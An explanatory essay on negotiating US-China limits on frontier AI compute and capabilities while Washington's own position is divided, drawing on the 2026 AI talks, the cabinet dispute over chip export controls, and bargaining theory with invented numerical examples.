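# Negotiating limits on frontier AI while the government's own position is unsettled

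## What would be limited, and who decides what a government wants?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same systems that write software and analyse data may also help an attacker break into computer networks or design a biological weapon, and governments have begun to discuss those risks together. Scholars have gone further, proposing that states agree to limit how much computing power a developer may use and how many advanced chips a country may hold, and to set tests a system must pass before its release. There is no evidence yet that any government is negotiating a ceiling on computing power or capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places the international proposals at a conceptual or early stage of negotiation. Any account of how such talks would run therefore relies on bargaining theory and on analogies with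 older talks, especially over arms and the environment.

Negotiators normally have instructions on what to propose, what they may concede and where to stop. A government's position is unsettled when its departments disagree about what it would accept, or when its leader has not decided. Its negotiators then have no instructions, vague ones, or ones that officials at home are still trying to change. What those officials disagree about depends on what the agreement would limit.

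### What an agreement could limit

Most proposals start with computing power, or "compute". A compute limit is an agreed cap on the computing power a party may use to train or run AI systems, or on the chips it may hold. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps chips perform. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

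Regulators already use training-compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, but not to cap training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. An international compute limit would prohibit training above a threshold or require developers to get permission for it. Belfield describes such a permission requirement as a possible later stage of domestic regulation and compares it to regulatory approval for rocket launches.

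The limit would count operations rather than ban dangerous abilities because developers know the size of a training run before they start, but often discover what a system can do only after they have trained or even released it. Belfield grants that a rule about abilities would be more direct. However, Ansari reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A developer who started from GPT-4's level and kept up that pace would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about fourteen months, and with better algorithms the same ability would need a smaller run. Governments that agree on a number must expect to reopen it, along with any domestic dispute it had settled.

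A ceiling on chip holdings would limit hardware instead of computing operations. Belfield proposes unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips, followed by random audits. Belfield also points out that, for many of the steps in making these chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. The ceiling would affect every use of the chips, including ordinary commercial services, so it would probably meet more opposition at home than a rule for a handful of giant training runs.

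A capability limit is an agreed ban or condition on AI systems that can do specified things, however much computing power they used. The parties might forbid systems that can attack computer networks without human direction. They would need a shared test for the forbidden ability, and they would often get the result only after the system existed. A milder version restricts release but not training. Belfield describes a "release gate" at which regulators let a developer deploy a high-risk system only after independent tests. The developer could still use the system internally while barred from selling it.

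All of these limits would need verification, so that each party could check that the other complies, but negotiators would have few tools for it. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Tamper-resistant meters built into the chips would help a treaty most, but not even working prototypes exist yet. Ansari cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry them. For now, officials who oppose a limit because the other side could cheat have a serious argument.

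Export controls differ from negotiated limits because one state imposes them on another. They require permission to sell or rent specified technology, here AI chips and computing power, to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023 without asking for China's consent, and Washington can loosen or tighten the rules alone. A negotiated limit binds the government that agrees to it as well as its rival, so American companies would have to stay under the ceiling too. One agreement could combine the two. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Access to chips would then be the reward for accepting limits,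 and the officials who administer the export rules would have a stake in the talks.

### How Washington arrives at instructions

In the United States, these questions fall to departments with different duties. The State Department conducts diplomacy, the Defense Department considers military advantage, and the Treasury handles finance and sanctions. The Commerce Department promotes American business and drafts the rules on chip exports. Its staff would probably also draft much of any rule implementing a compute limit.

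Departments work out a common position before or during talks through the interagency process. President Trump set its rules at the start of his second term in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). Work begins in policy coordination committees, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the National Security Council (NSC) staff, the White House officials who coordinate foreign and defence policy. The next levels up are a committee of deputy secretaries, the Principals Committee of Cabinet members, and finally the NSC itself, which the president chairs. The Principals Committee decides by consensus, which means every voting member present must back the same option or formally abstain. One formal objection is enough to send the matter up to the NSC.

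Under this memorandum, the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Energy are members of the NSC, but the Secretary of Commerce, whose department writes the chip rules, can attend only if the National Security Advisor extends an invitation. The Advisor also controls the agendas of the NSC and the Principals Committee, and members can only propose items. A disagreement can therefore last for months because nobody schedules a meeting to resolve it.

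Part of the NSC staff's job is to report the departments' differences accurately to the president and help him resolve them. In May 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Trump and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, were cutting the 350-person staff by about half and moving many of its powers to State and Defense. With fewer White House staff to mediate, the departments would have to settle more of their disputes themselves.

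Authority to negotiate comes separately, through the "Circular 175" procedure. Under *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's manual, officials may not open negotiations on a significant agreement, or even exploratory talks, until the Secretary of State or a designated officer authorises them in writing. They need further written authority to sign. Other agencies with a substantial interest must clear the request, and the manual gives Defense and Commerce as examples.

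How much say Congress has depends on the form of the agreement. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can conclude other agreements under an existing treaty, under legislation or on his own constitutional authority. When an agreement rests on legislation, Congress may authorize it in advance, approve the signed text afterwards, or require both (Congressional Research Service, 2023). An agreement that rests on the president's authority alone must not contradict a statute, and a ceiling that binds private companies might well need a new statute. The duty to report agreements to Congress also covers some non-binding instruments, under an amendment described in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*.

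### Four kinds of unsettled position

A foreign delegation waiting for an answer from Washington can't tell why none has come. There could be any of four reasons, and they call for different remedies. The examples are invented except where a real dispute is named.

A delegation may be unable to answer a proposal because its government has not yet formed a position. For example, Chinese negotiators might propose a joint test for AI systems that can help design pathogens before any American department has worked out what the test would reveal about American laboratories. Analysis and a meeting would be enough for the American government to form a position.

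Departments can hold rival positions, as when Commerce would trade looser chip controls for a ceiling on training runs and Defense would refuse. Each department knows what it wants, so more study may not help, and someone above them has to choose. The next section discusses a real dispute between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

A government's position can remain unsettled because the department that must implement it resists. For example, the president might accept a cap on chip holdings while officials at Commerce, who must write the rule, keep asking for more studies and leave open which chips count. The government would appear to have decided, and the other side might not learn otherwise until after signing.

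A leader may keep a choice open on purpose. For example, a president may have a finished paper on release testing but decline to pick an option before a summit, perhaps to see what China offers or to avoid a fight with AI companies. Nothing the departments do will speed up his decision.

The boundary between deliberate indecision and poor coordination is not firm. A president who wants to keep his options open may find it useful to let two cabinet secretaries go on disagreeing, and an outsider would then mistake a deliberate choice for a failure of coordination.

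### Departments or the president?

Political scientists have argued over whether departments' quarrels matter if a president can end them since Graham Allison published his study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, first as an article in 1969 and then as the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. In his "bureaucratic politics" account, policy results from bargaining among officials at different levels of a hierarchy, and may be something none of them intended. An official's post largely predicts his opinion, or "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison developed the approach with Morton Halperin in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972). Officials need not be cynical when they defend their organisation's interests. *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, published by E-International Relations, recounts that both men held that officials come to see their organisation's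 health as crucial to the nation. A Commerce official who defends chip sales and a Defense official who attacks them would then both believe that they were serving the country, and the delegation's instructions would be whatever compromise they reached.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) objects that this picture hides the president's power. The president appoints and can dismiss the heads of departments, influences their budgets and decides who gets to speak to him. Officials also don't reliably take the positions their departments' interests would suggest. In the missile crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara was the first to call for a diplomatic response. When departments pursue their own policies, Krasner blames leaders for failing to assert control, and he warns that talk of an unmanageable bureaucracy gives those leaders an excuse.

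Twenty years later Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They found two main reasons. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for him. Subordinates may also know more than he does about the problem, the options or what happens to his orders, although he can narrow that gap by attending to the issue. Bendor and Hammond cite Kohl's 1975 test of several models, in which bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides gave an issue little attention or lacked clear preferences.

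They also separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs, a distinction that Allison blurs. Two secretaries may both want to keep a lead over China and differ only on whether China could hide a large training run, and evidence could resolve that disagreement. Evidence will help much less if one wants revenue from chip sales and the other wants to deny China the chips. Schub, in *Informing the Leader*, likewise plays down parochial interests and traces departments' influence to the information they gather, with some advisers specialising in an adversary's politics and others in its military strength. He studies crises, in which leaders have little time, so the finding may apply only partly to slow talks about AI.

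The critics are more convincing where a president cares about an issue and knows what he wants. An unsettled position often means that he does not yet know what he wants or has not attended to the issue, and the critics concede that departments matter in those cases. Krasner, one of the critics, also found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out policy than on how leaders make it. At the height of the missile crisis, Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba, and Allison's evidence suggests that the ships did not move promptly. A compute limit would require years of rules, company reports and inspections, and no president would watch them as closely as Kennedy watched that blockade.

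### The terms of bargaining, in one example

Suppose the United States and China are discussing a ceiling on the compute either may use in a single training run, measured in units of 10²⁷ FLOP. All the numbers are invented. American companies plan very large runs, so Washington wants a high ceiling and Beijing wants a low one. The State Department would accept any ceiling of 3 or more, the Commerce Department wants at least 6, and Beijing will accept no more than 9.

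A party's *reservation point* is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no agreement. Beijing's is 9. Washington's is 3 if the president is ready to overrule Commerce and 6 if he is not. Until he decides, his negotiators do not know which offers they must refuse.

An agreement is in a government's *win-set* if everyone whose consent is needed at home would approve it. If both departments must agree, the American win-set starts at 6, and the two governments can settle anywhere from 6 to 9. If Commerce has no veto, they can settle anywhere from 3 to 9. The smaller range leaves less room for a deal but rules out the terms Washington likes least, which is why Thomas Schelling and Robert Putnam thought constraints at home could help a negotiator.

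*Ratification* covers any domestic approval an agreement needs, including that of the departments that must carry it out. Approval can be formal, such as a Senate vote, or informal, such as the willingness of Commerce officials to write and enforce the rule. A president who signs at 4 over those officials' objections may win the vote but see little of the agreement carried out.

*Delay* means putting off a proposal, a reply or a signature, by choice or because no position exists. For example, Beijing might offer 7 in March and still have no reply from Washington by June. Beijing cannot easily tell whether the president is holding out for 8 or the State and Commerce departments are still arguing.

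*Linkage* makes agreement on one issue depend on another. Beijing might accept 8 if Washington licensed the export of a chip it now withholds. The offer could save the deal, but would also bring in officials who had no say over training runs.

*Sequencing* means choosing the order in which to take up issues, parties or domestic approvals. The United States could agree with China on how to report accidents before either side mentions a ceiling, consult its allies first, or get the Commerce Department's consent before it proposes a figure abroad.

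Finally, a *back channel* consists of private talks that bypass the official delegation and often the departments behind it. The president's envoy might sound out Beijing on 5 while Commerce still believed 6 was the floor. He would quickly learn whether a deal was possible, but Commerce would still have to write the rule.

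## What have the US-China AI talks produced so far?

By 21 November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to open a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for AI incidents, and keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has announced a limit on compute or capabilities, and press accounts of the meetings mention no proposal for one.

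### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that neither side had made clear what the talks would cover. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no joint projects or new rules, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American export controls on chips.

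In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two leaders formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. The statement did not limit what AI systems either country could train.

By May 2026 the two governments had gone two years without a formal dialogue on AI risks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May, and on 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare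 earths but doesn't mention AI. Yet Bessent ranked planned talks on AI "protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, and could start within four to eight weeks.

The talks seem to have started after 3 September, when Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University still dated the last official AI dialogue to May 2024 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Bessent met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese readout, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described consultations on economics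 and trade and mentioned AI only in one sentence at the end, without detail.

The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 11 November, Bessent still listed a direct alert channel among his aims for the next summit, along with shared methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So the channel was probably not yet working seven weeks after it was announced.

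Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had planned to meet He Lifeng separately there to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the alert channel, but press accounts up to 21 November report no result from that session. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, as CNA reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

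### What each government says it agreed to

Each government issued its own written version of the September results. The November results are known from a Chinese readout and from what Trump and Bessent told the press.

| Claimed result | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November | Detailed agenda and participants |
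| Incident channel (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump says both leaders want regulations | A pledge of greater cooperation on AI | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent says the leaders agreed to it | Xi says AI must remain under human control | What counts as major, and what a human must do |

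The incident channel has the best support of these. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both September texts, which describe the channel in almost the same words apart from the name of the technology. However, they give few details about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. For example, if an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, the texts don't settle whether Beijing would have to report the break-in or could wait until it knew the cause.

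The US and China have given different accounts even of a minor point, what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term. China's Foreign Ministry treated the term as an American preference. It replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

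The same could be true of the guardrails. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum safeguards but does not define them. Bloomberg's and Reuters' reports from Shenzhen do not use the phrase "minimum guardrails". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but neither leader has said which ones.

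Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November, but his wording shifted. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He also said that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

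Xi's statement was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's claim alongside Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control. Xi had said much the same at the White House in September and at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, so his words in Shenzhen may have been a standing position rather than a new promise about armed forces. The US government had not published its own account of the meeting when Bloomberg filed its report, which ran in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

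If Bessent's account is right, the leaders went further than Biden and Xi did in 2024, since the new rule would reach beyond nuclear weapons. But it would not limit AI capabilities. Both countries could still build a system able to fight a campaign on its own, provided a person took part in the decision to use it. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" over AI.

### The quarrel over chips

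While Bessent was preparing to discuss AI risks with China, he was also fighting the Commerce Department over export controls on chips. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted tighter controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees them, wanted looser ones. The Los Angeles Times reported in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* that Bessent had pushed for new restrictions for months. Other advisers who opposed a commercial fight with Beijing had slowed him down, as had Trump's courtship of Xi.

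Their disagreement goes back at least to 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China and pay the US government a quarter of the proceeds. Senior officials could not agree on what safeguards to attach, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished. China then bought few of the chips and encouraged its own chipmakers instead, while Chinese companies rented computing power in other countries.

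Renting chips gets around a rule that covers only their sale. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can legally buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese AI developer train its model on them over the internet, without any chip entering China.

The quarrel became public over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for leaving Megaspeed off a trade blacklist, and accused Lutnick of failing to act despite months of warnings from national-security officials. In mid-November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

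Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue more restrictions, but Lutnick held back, objecting that they would start a trade war with China, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* (2026). Trump sounded less insistent in public. On 16 November, as he left for Asia, he said one view was to avoid insulting China and the other was to "do what you have to do". "You can't say either is wrong or right," he added. He also seemed to defend the delay on the grounds that new curbs might have led to a confrontation.

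The Commerce Department issued an interim rule the same day, hours before Bessent and Trump departed. Under the rule, overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users before they can access American chips. Sellers also need additional licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

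Officials enforcing a compute limit would need similar records of who uses the chips, because a developer could otherwise evade a ceiling on training runs by renting computing power abroad under another name. But the rule collects that information only for the United States and offers China nothing in return.

Before the trip, Bessent had said that Commerce "has the pen", meaning that only Lutnick's department could act. Commerce did issue the rule, but Bloomberg later reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the text. The White House can evidently take the drafting away from a reluctant department, at least for a rule that a president wants before a summit. Commerce would presumably still have to process the licences and investigate violations, and Lutnick's officials could be as strict or as lenient in that work as they chose.

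It is unclear from the reports why Washington took so long. If the Washington Post is right about the three instructions, Trump had made up his mind and a department resisted him. If his remarks on 16 November reflected his real view, he had not yet chosen between two cabinet secretaries, or preferred not to. Both could be true at different times. He may have asked for restrictions privately and then hesitated each time Lutnick described the trade war they might cause.

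After the summit, Bessent played down the dispute and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". That fits Krasner's argument that a president can end his departments' quarrels when he chooses. But ending this one took months, and on the day the rule came out Trump was still telling reporters that he hadn't decided.

Unusually for a negotiator, Bessent leads the AI talks with China and also led the campaign to deny it chips. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling that work on shared risks would not come at the expense of chip limits. Lutnick, who would have gone easier on China over chips, was not among the American participants Xinhua named at the New York talks. Beijing was therefore discussing AI safety with the camp least willing to let it have the chips it most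 wanted.

### Whether to limit American companies at all

Apart from the dispute over which chips China may buy or rent, Washington is debating whether to restrict American developers, as a compute limit would. Prominent figures in technology and politics called for stricter AI regulation in the weeks before the September summit. One was Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) asked companies to coordinate the pace of development and governments to cooperate on it.

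Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, Arab News reported in *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that he had promised never to hold the technology back.

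In June his administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum that treat AI security as a matter of national security and encourage tests of the most capable models, according to Xiao. But in May Bessent had praised the companies' cooperation because it was voluntary, and said the government did not want to stifle innovation. An American delegation could hardly offer China a binding ceiling on training runs while the president refused to impose one at home, but it could offer to share test methods or report accidents, the subjects Bessent took to Shenzhen.

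### How Beijing reads the split

Chinese officials have not publicly described the US administration as divided. When the new chip rule came out, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and a departure from the consensus between the two countries. He promised "necessary measures" and addressed the complaint to the United States as a whole.

Claims about what Beijing privately thinks come mostly from analysts. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was "Xi's best option", and that Xi's team should negotiate with the friendlier members of the administration before the Miami summit. Bloomberg added that officials in Beijing realise divisions within the administration are driving the latest curbs, but it did not name those officials. On this view, Beijing has reason to cultivate the president and wait for him to restrain his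 cabinet.

Xi's conduct in Shenzhen fits that reading. He broke with protocol to greet Trump at the airport, and the Chinese readout left out chip controls and the Nvidia scandal, as Reuters reported in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, published in The Standard. But Xi also had a trade truce to protect, and might have given the same welcome to a president whose cabinet agreed with him.

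Other Chinese observers make less of the quarrel. Shen Weizhong, a former Foreign Ministry official now at a Beijing think tank, told Reuters that the Chinese see such noises as a natural part of the relationship and have learned to fulfil their promises step by step. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the summit would not change Washington's basic choice to compete with China. If Beijing shares Zhu's view, it would not expect much from a victory for Lutnick either.

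Beijing has seen Trump and his officials disagree about whether arms sales to Taiwan are negotiable. In May Trump called a pending arms package for Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China. In June Rubio told lawmakers that the sales were not up for negotiation, and the package has been stalled since. American officials now insist that export controls are not up for negotiation either, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether Trump agrees.

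### What is known of China's own divisions

There is little public evidence about disagreements inside the Chinese government. Public sources show which agencies took part in the talks, but not what they argued about beforehand.

The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in Geneva, with support from the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs noted that China's usual technical negotiators on AI governance did not lead, and inferred that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington. Both governments have since handed the subject to officials who deal mainly with economic matters. In China, the vice-premier who conducts the trade talks took it over in 2026. In the US, it moved to the Treasury from the National Security Council and the State Department,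 which handled it in 2024.

None of this shows whether the industry ministry wants American chips badly enough to accept limits, or whether the internet regulator would object. Chinese scholars differ openly on some of these questions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes exchanging information on accidents and testing methods, but warns that China would not accept a review system that Washington defined alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes building on the 2024 nuclear statement by agreeing "red lines", adding more detailed controls and bringing in other nuclear powers. Aisafetychina, which summarised their proposals, cautions that such views are not official policy, although they help shape the debate.

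There is less evidence about the Chinese government's own aims. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a broader agenda than Bessent's concern with non-state actors. But in September Xiao wrote that Beijing had yet to publicly state a clear agenda or specific objectives. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese departments disagree, Xi has not decided, or Beijing has a firm position it prefers to keep private.

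The silence about the Communist Party's own bodies and the armed forces is a particular problem for the understanding Bessent described, because the Chinese military would have to keep a human involved in its decisions and no account of the summit reports what its commanders think. There is much the same gap about the Pentagon's views, since Bessent, who announced the rule, runs the Treasury.

### Would a united Washington have got more?

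Divisions within the US government are an obvious explanation for such modest results. The president's advisers spent the week before Shenzhen blaming one another, and a divided government may never propose a major concession because some department would object. Outsiders might not guess that the lack of a proposal was due to this infighting.

The 2024 talks give some reason to doubt this. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation to Geneva, without a comparable public feud. The talks produced no concrete agreement, and the nuclear statement followed six months later. Trump's cabinet fought openly and still got a dialogue, an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, a wider military understanding. This doesn't prove that division helps, because Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and AI systems had become far more capable, so both leaders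 had more reason to act. Biden's officials may also have disagreed in private.

There is also no sign that a win for either camp would have brought limits on frontier AI closer. Bessent wants to deny China chips so that American companies stay ahead. He told CNBC that their "substantial lead" is the country's best protection against foreign AI, according to *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026). Lutnick wants to avoid a trade war, but no report suggests that he would accept limits on American training runs in exchange for better relations. The two men disagree about how to treat China, and settling that disagreement could leave the race between American and Chinese developers unchanged.

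Rivalry also explains China's caution. Remler described American restrictions as the key obstacle to China's progress in AI. A government that blames its rival's chip controls for its lag has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Xi's aim in the summits was simply "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

The split probably affected the timing of the new rule, which came out three days before a summit where the two sides planned to discuss AI safety. If Trump had settled the chip question in the summer, the rule need not have come out so close to the summit. Xiao had warned in September against announcing new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Beijing protested but then pledged more cooperation on AI, so the damage to this meeting looks small.

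Trump's own uncertainty may matter more than the disagreement among his officials. In May he told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that they were hard to impose while the two countries were competing. In September he wanted to leave AI alone, and in November he said that both leaders favoured regulations. Even if Bessent and Lutnick resolved all their differences over chips, that would not settle what the president would accept for American AI companies.

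Rivalry is therefore enough to explain why the talks have produced no limit on frontier AI, while the split among US departments helps explain when the chip rule appeared and why American signals conflicted. No report has appeared that China proposed a specific limit and Washington could not answer because its departments disagreed. Such a report would be strong evidence that the split mattered more.

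## Does a divided government get better or worse terms?

The quarrel in President Trump's cabinet could affect the terms of any limit on frontier AI that the United States and China negotiate, though it may not explain why they haven't agreed on one. Bargaining theorists have argued since the 1950s that opposition at home can help a negotiator get better terms, even though one might expect it to lead to worse ones. Their argument depends on the other side knowing what the opponents at home will refuse, and a government that hasn't made up its mind cannot provide that information.

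### How tied hands can help

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the idea with the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 if he had to, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller learns of the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer has gained by giving up his freedom to pay more.

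A purchasing agent gets the same advantage if his board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Schelling thought the US government could use it too. If the president's negotiators are free to make the best deal they can, their foreign partners may believe the Americans would rather concede than go home with nothing. If a statute sets the American position, and Congress clearly won't change it in time, the partners have to treat that position as fixed. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

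The bet works only if the seller knows about it and cannot undo it. The seller might, for example, offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer. Both sides may also commit to positions so far apart that there is no sale.

A department's objection constrains a president less than a statute does, because a formal objection in the Principals Committee only sends the question up to the president. A Chinese negotiator who hears that the Commerce Department would never accept a low ceiling on training runs can answer that the president could order it to. Beijing could also lobby Commerce directly. Alicia Garcia Herrero effectively recommends this when she advises Xi's team to negotiate with the friendlier members of the administration. If Congress passed a law forbidding any ceiling below a stated number of FLOP, Beijing could read the limit for itself and would have nobody in the cabinet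 to lobby.

### Better terms, fewer deals

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) expands Schelling's point into a general account of negotiation as a "two-level game". A leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the people whose support he needs at home, and an agreement has to satisfy both. His "win-set" is the range of agreements that would gain approval at home. A large win-set makes a deal more likely because it is more likely to overlap with the other government's. But if foreign negotiators know that almost any deal would gain approval in the leader's country, they have no reason to offer him much.

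A government can improve its terms by narrowing its win-set, the range of agreements it could get approved at home, for example by requiring a larger majority for approval. If it narrows the win-set further, there may be no overlap with the other side's, and the talks may deadlock. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

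Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for a government that breaks its word because it cannot get approval at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to approve the change. Foreign governments may find it hard to tell such a failure from cheating, especially since a government that cheats has good reason to claim it had no choice. If a president signed a compute limit and the Commerce Department never finished the rule to enforce it, Beijing would have the same trouble telling whether the United States had cheated.

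### Three departments and a compute ceiling

An invented example shows both effects of a win-set, and what changes when nobody abroad knows its size. Suppose again that the United States and China are discussing a ceiling on a single training run, but with new figures. The State Department would accept any ceiling of at least 10^26.5 FLOP, the Commerce Department at least 10^27, and the Defense Department at least 10^27.8. China will accept any ceiling up to 10^27.5 and prefers lower ones. Adding 0.5 to the exponent roughly triples the computing power.

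For simplicity, suppose that China values an agreement at 27.5 minus the exponent and no agreement at zero. China makes one offer, which Washington can only accept or refuse, so China will offer the lowest ceiling that the necessary departments would accept.

| Consent the president needs | China's best offer | Value to China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One department | 10^26.5 | 1.0 | A deal at State's minimum |
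| Two departments | 10^27 | 0.5 | A deal at Commerce's minimum |
| All three departments | None that both sides accept | 0 | No deal |

If China knows that the president needs Commerce's approval as well as State's, American companies get a ceiling about three times as high, and the agreement is no less certain. This fits Schelling's argument that a negotiator can gain from being constrained at home. If the president also needs Defense's approval, there is no agreement, because the lowest ceiling Defense would accept is higher than the highest China would accept.

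Now suppose China isn't sure whether the president needs one department or two. An offer of 10^26.5 is worth 1.0 to China if one department is enough and nothing otherwise, so its expected value equals the probability that one is enough. An offer of 10^27 succeeds in either case and is worth 0.5. China will therefore make the low offer whenever it thinks the probability is above 0.5. If the probability is 0.7, the talks fail 30 per cent of the time, even though State, Commerce and China would all have accepted 10^27.

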